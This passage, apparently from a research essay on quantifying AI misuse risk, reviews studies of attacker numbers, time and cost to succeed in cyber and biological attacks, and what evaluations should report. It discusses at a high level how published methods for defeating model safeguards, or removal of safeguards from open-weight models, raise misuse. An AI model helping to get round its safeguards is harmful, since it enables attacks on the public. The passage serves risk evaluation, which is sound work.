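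The survey also provides estimates of how the chance of success rises with time, although these are opinions, not measurements. The median respondent gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. Combining these with the survey's figures on persistence, Righetti calculates that people who keep going for at least a year account for 63 percent of the expected successes. Since most novices would quit much earlier, Righetti concludes that AI would have to help them succeed within three to six months to increase the risk greatly. A trial that recorded only eventual success could not show whether a model had helped novices succeed that quickly.

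In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate how many cyber attackers there are and how many attacks each launches in a year. They built nine models of different attacks, using a method they set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine security experts estimated how each number would change as AI became able to solve harder test problems. For the other eight models, the researchers used estimates from a language model playing five imaginary experts.

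The models generally show more attacks with AI, with the largest increases in phishing and data theft. But the human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability that an attack would succeed. The language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower than the experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and the estimates of attempts are among the least reliable.

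More recent work has not solved this problem. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success. In their model, AI can raise the first two. Their cybercrime figures are their own illustrative assumptions, and they judge the evidence on biology too thin to support any numerical threshold.

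There is better data on the chance of success. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. No model from before 2026 had done so. These results depend on how much computing the tester allows. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

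Once AI can carry out a whole attack, the number of attempts may depend less on how many people are willing to do the work than on how much computing attackers can afford. One person could start a thousand attacks in an afternoon. For that kind of crime, how much money people are willing to spend is probably a better basis for estimating misuse than how many hours they are willing to work.

*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a mathematical study of attacks on mobile networks, assumes, as Florêncio and Herley do, that attackers enter only when their expected gain exceeds their costs. The expected gain is inversely proportional to a measure of how costly effort is, and AI could lower that measure. If an attacker expects a gain of 80 against costs of 100, halving the measure raises the gain to 160 and the attacker enters. The study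 does not estimate how many attackers are close to entering.

Practitioners who deal with online abuse, interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), expect the number of offenders to grow. They said that easy tools widen the range of people who can cause harm, and one expected more individual fraudsters. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates attempts, success and severity separately for catastrophic terrorism, with less confidence about attempts than about success. The interviews and the ratings both reflect informed judgement rather than counts of offenders or attempts.

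### Google DeepMind's cost framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) focuses on the resources attacks require instead of the number of attackers. The researchers borrowed an idea from inflation statistics, which track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven common types of cyberattack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They chose these using databases of past attacks and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

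Researchers divided 13 major past attacks into phases to find which phases were expensive. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much money a colleague of average skill would need to repeat the attacks without AI. The researchers valued the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost. Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and averaged 36 percent of the cost.

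These shares limit how much AI can save attackers. If AI halved the cost of preparing the tools and changed nothing else, an attack with the average share would cost 18 percent less. Even if AI made that phase free, 64 percent of the cost would remain. But an expensive phase isn't always the one that limits the attack, as the money mule example showed.

In the framework's last stage, testers measure how much AI reduces the cost of each bottleneck and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model. The paper describes this score as an aim and does not report one. It does report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of 50 practice challenges, including 40 percent of those on avoiding detection but only about 6 percent of those on exploiting flaws. The paper also charts the phases in which AI might reduce costs.

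Solve rates alone don't show how much time a model saves an attacker. Suppose a phase takes ten hours by hand, and trying the model first takes an hour. If the model succeeds 40 percent of the time, the expected total is 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 hours. If it succeeds 6 percent of the time, the expected total is 10.4 hours, and the attacker would be better off working by hand. To calculate a score, the researchers would have needed to know how long each challenge takes a person by hand and how long it takes to prompt the model and check its work. Their framework lists time to completion as a proposed measurement, but the published test did not include it.

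The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* takes a similar view of biology. It argues that capability is better understood as a cost than as something a person either has or lacks.

### Objections to measuring time

One committed person may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a measure that mainly tracks how many casual offenders give up would miss most of the danger. This is a good reason to keep testing whether a model makes such an act possible at all, and for the worst harms that test should probably come first.

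But the required time also affects how many committed people can finish. Righetti estimates that of those who would spend a month, 32 percent would spend three months and 8 percent would spend a year. An AI system that reduced a year's work to three months would therefore quadruple the number of people who persist long enough. A shorter project also gives the police less time to notice it.

AI could also help in ways that don't save time. If it raised the highest possible chance of success in the invented example from 0.5 to 0.8, the unprotected model would lead to 1.08 successes a year instead of 0.68, even though the work still took 74 days. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. Evaluators should report both how high the time-cost curve rises and how quickly it reaches that height.

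Hands-on skill is harder to express in hours. Few novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core laboratory tasks in eight weeks, and nobody knows whether the others would have needed ten weeks, two years or a good teacher. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that unwritten laboratory skills and uncertain biological data make it hard to measure what AI adds and to establish credible baselines.

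A curve showing the share of people who succeed within a given time can account for those who never succeed, because it can level off well below 100 percent. It can't show what happens after the trial ends, so extending an eight-week result to two years is guesswork. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring several parts of the work separately: finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. That would at least show whether AI had saved time on the part that stops people.

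Shared shortcuts are a more serious problem for any estimate of how well safeguards work. If someone publishes a general method for defeating a model's safeguards, the 60 extra days in the invented example disappear for everyone, and successes rise from 0.092 to 0.68 a year. If the publicity also doubled the number of attempts, successes would reach 1.35 a year. The average time a red team needed would then be almost useless for predicting how long the next user would take.

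Clymer and colleagues simulated this situation with invented figures. After the method appeared, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices still had months of other work to do. A developer who can improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month would have time to do so. But the simulation assumes that the published method doesn't attract new people, and the surge of images on X makes that doubtful for some kinds of misuse. Clymer and colleagues also accept that a month would be too slow if a model let people cause harm within days.

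The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, doesn't have even that month, because it can't repair the safeguards or withdraw access once people have copies. Only one person may need to do the work of removing the safeguards, and only once, so that effort should count for very little in an estimate of how many others will misuse the model.

Measurements of cost soon go out of date because prices are falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that takes $90 of AI use today would cost about $7 in a year, and a six-month-old figure would be more than three times the current cost.

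These measurements are still worth making, as long as each one is dated and repeated. A result such as "the model can do this" doesn't go out of date in the same way, but it also doesn't show a thirteenfold fall in cost. Cheaper AI doesn't reduce the rest of the effort, though, such as the 20 hours a person might still spend checking the results and finding a buyer for stolen data.

### Which earlier evidence applies to which misuse

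| AI misuse | Closest earlier evidence | What it suggests if effort falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of real people, harassment and petty fraud | Grok's images and booter customers | Many more attempts, including by people with little interest |
| Ransomware and other skilled crime for profit | Booter operators, LockBit affiliates and exploited flaws | More attacks where they pay and no other step limits them |
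| Harmful answers to someone in a suicidal crisis | Paracetamol packs, locked boxes and pesticide bans | Little lasting change in attempts, but possibly more deaths |
| Published ways around safeguards | The release of Mirai's code | More capable offenders, with an unknown effect on total attacks |
| A catastrophic biological attack | None that is close; laboratory trials cover only the chance of success | An unknown change in attempts |

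Evidence from one row shouldn't be used to fill gaps in another. The surge on X depended on huge numbers of people being willing to type a sentence for a joke, so it doesn't mean that easier laboratory work would multiply biological attacks sixfold. The locked boxes in Sri Lanka also don't show that small barriers fail against petty fraud, since someone in a crisis and someone looking for easy money may give up at very different points.

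Zhuo and colleagues also expect attackers to break in through neglected software and then move into more sensitive systems connected to it. If so, the average harm from each success could change along with the number of attacks, so a developer should not treat D as fixed either.

### What an evaluation should report

A trial with a fixed time limit can reveal little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, describes a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used the developer's new model, Beam, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

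The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But every participant had AI, so the trial had no comparison group without it. A score of zero after five hours also doesn't show what the same person could do in five weeks. Attempts in the uplift model last more than two weeks, so this trial provides one point at the very start of the curve.

An evaluation that could support an estimate of misuse would report the following:

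- Which offenders the participants represent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that evaluators specify this in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time available.
- The share of people who had succeeded at several points in time, with AI and with the best other resources, counting those who quit or never finished.
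- The hours each person worked, separately from the model's running time and the money spent, including time spent on failed attempts and checking.
- Separate results for novices and experts, and for each stage of the task, with the stage at which most people stopped.
- How long it took the first person to get past the safeguards, how long it took someone who already had the method, and how quickly the developer could block it.
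- The model version, the date, the computing allowance and the price, with a date for repeating the test.
- The assumed number of attempts and willingness to pay, the evidence for each, and how the estimate changes if attempts double or more people persist.

Much of this requires better records rather than larger trials. A laboratory that already pays people to attempt a task can record when each person passes a stage or gives up, and a red team can time how long a second user takes with a method the first one found. However, participants would need more than five hours, and following novices for months is expensive. METR's proposal to combine occasional full trials with quicker tests would limit the cost, provided developers check whether the quick tests predict the full trials' results.
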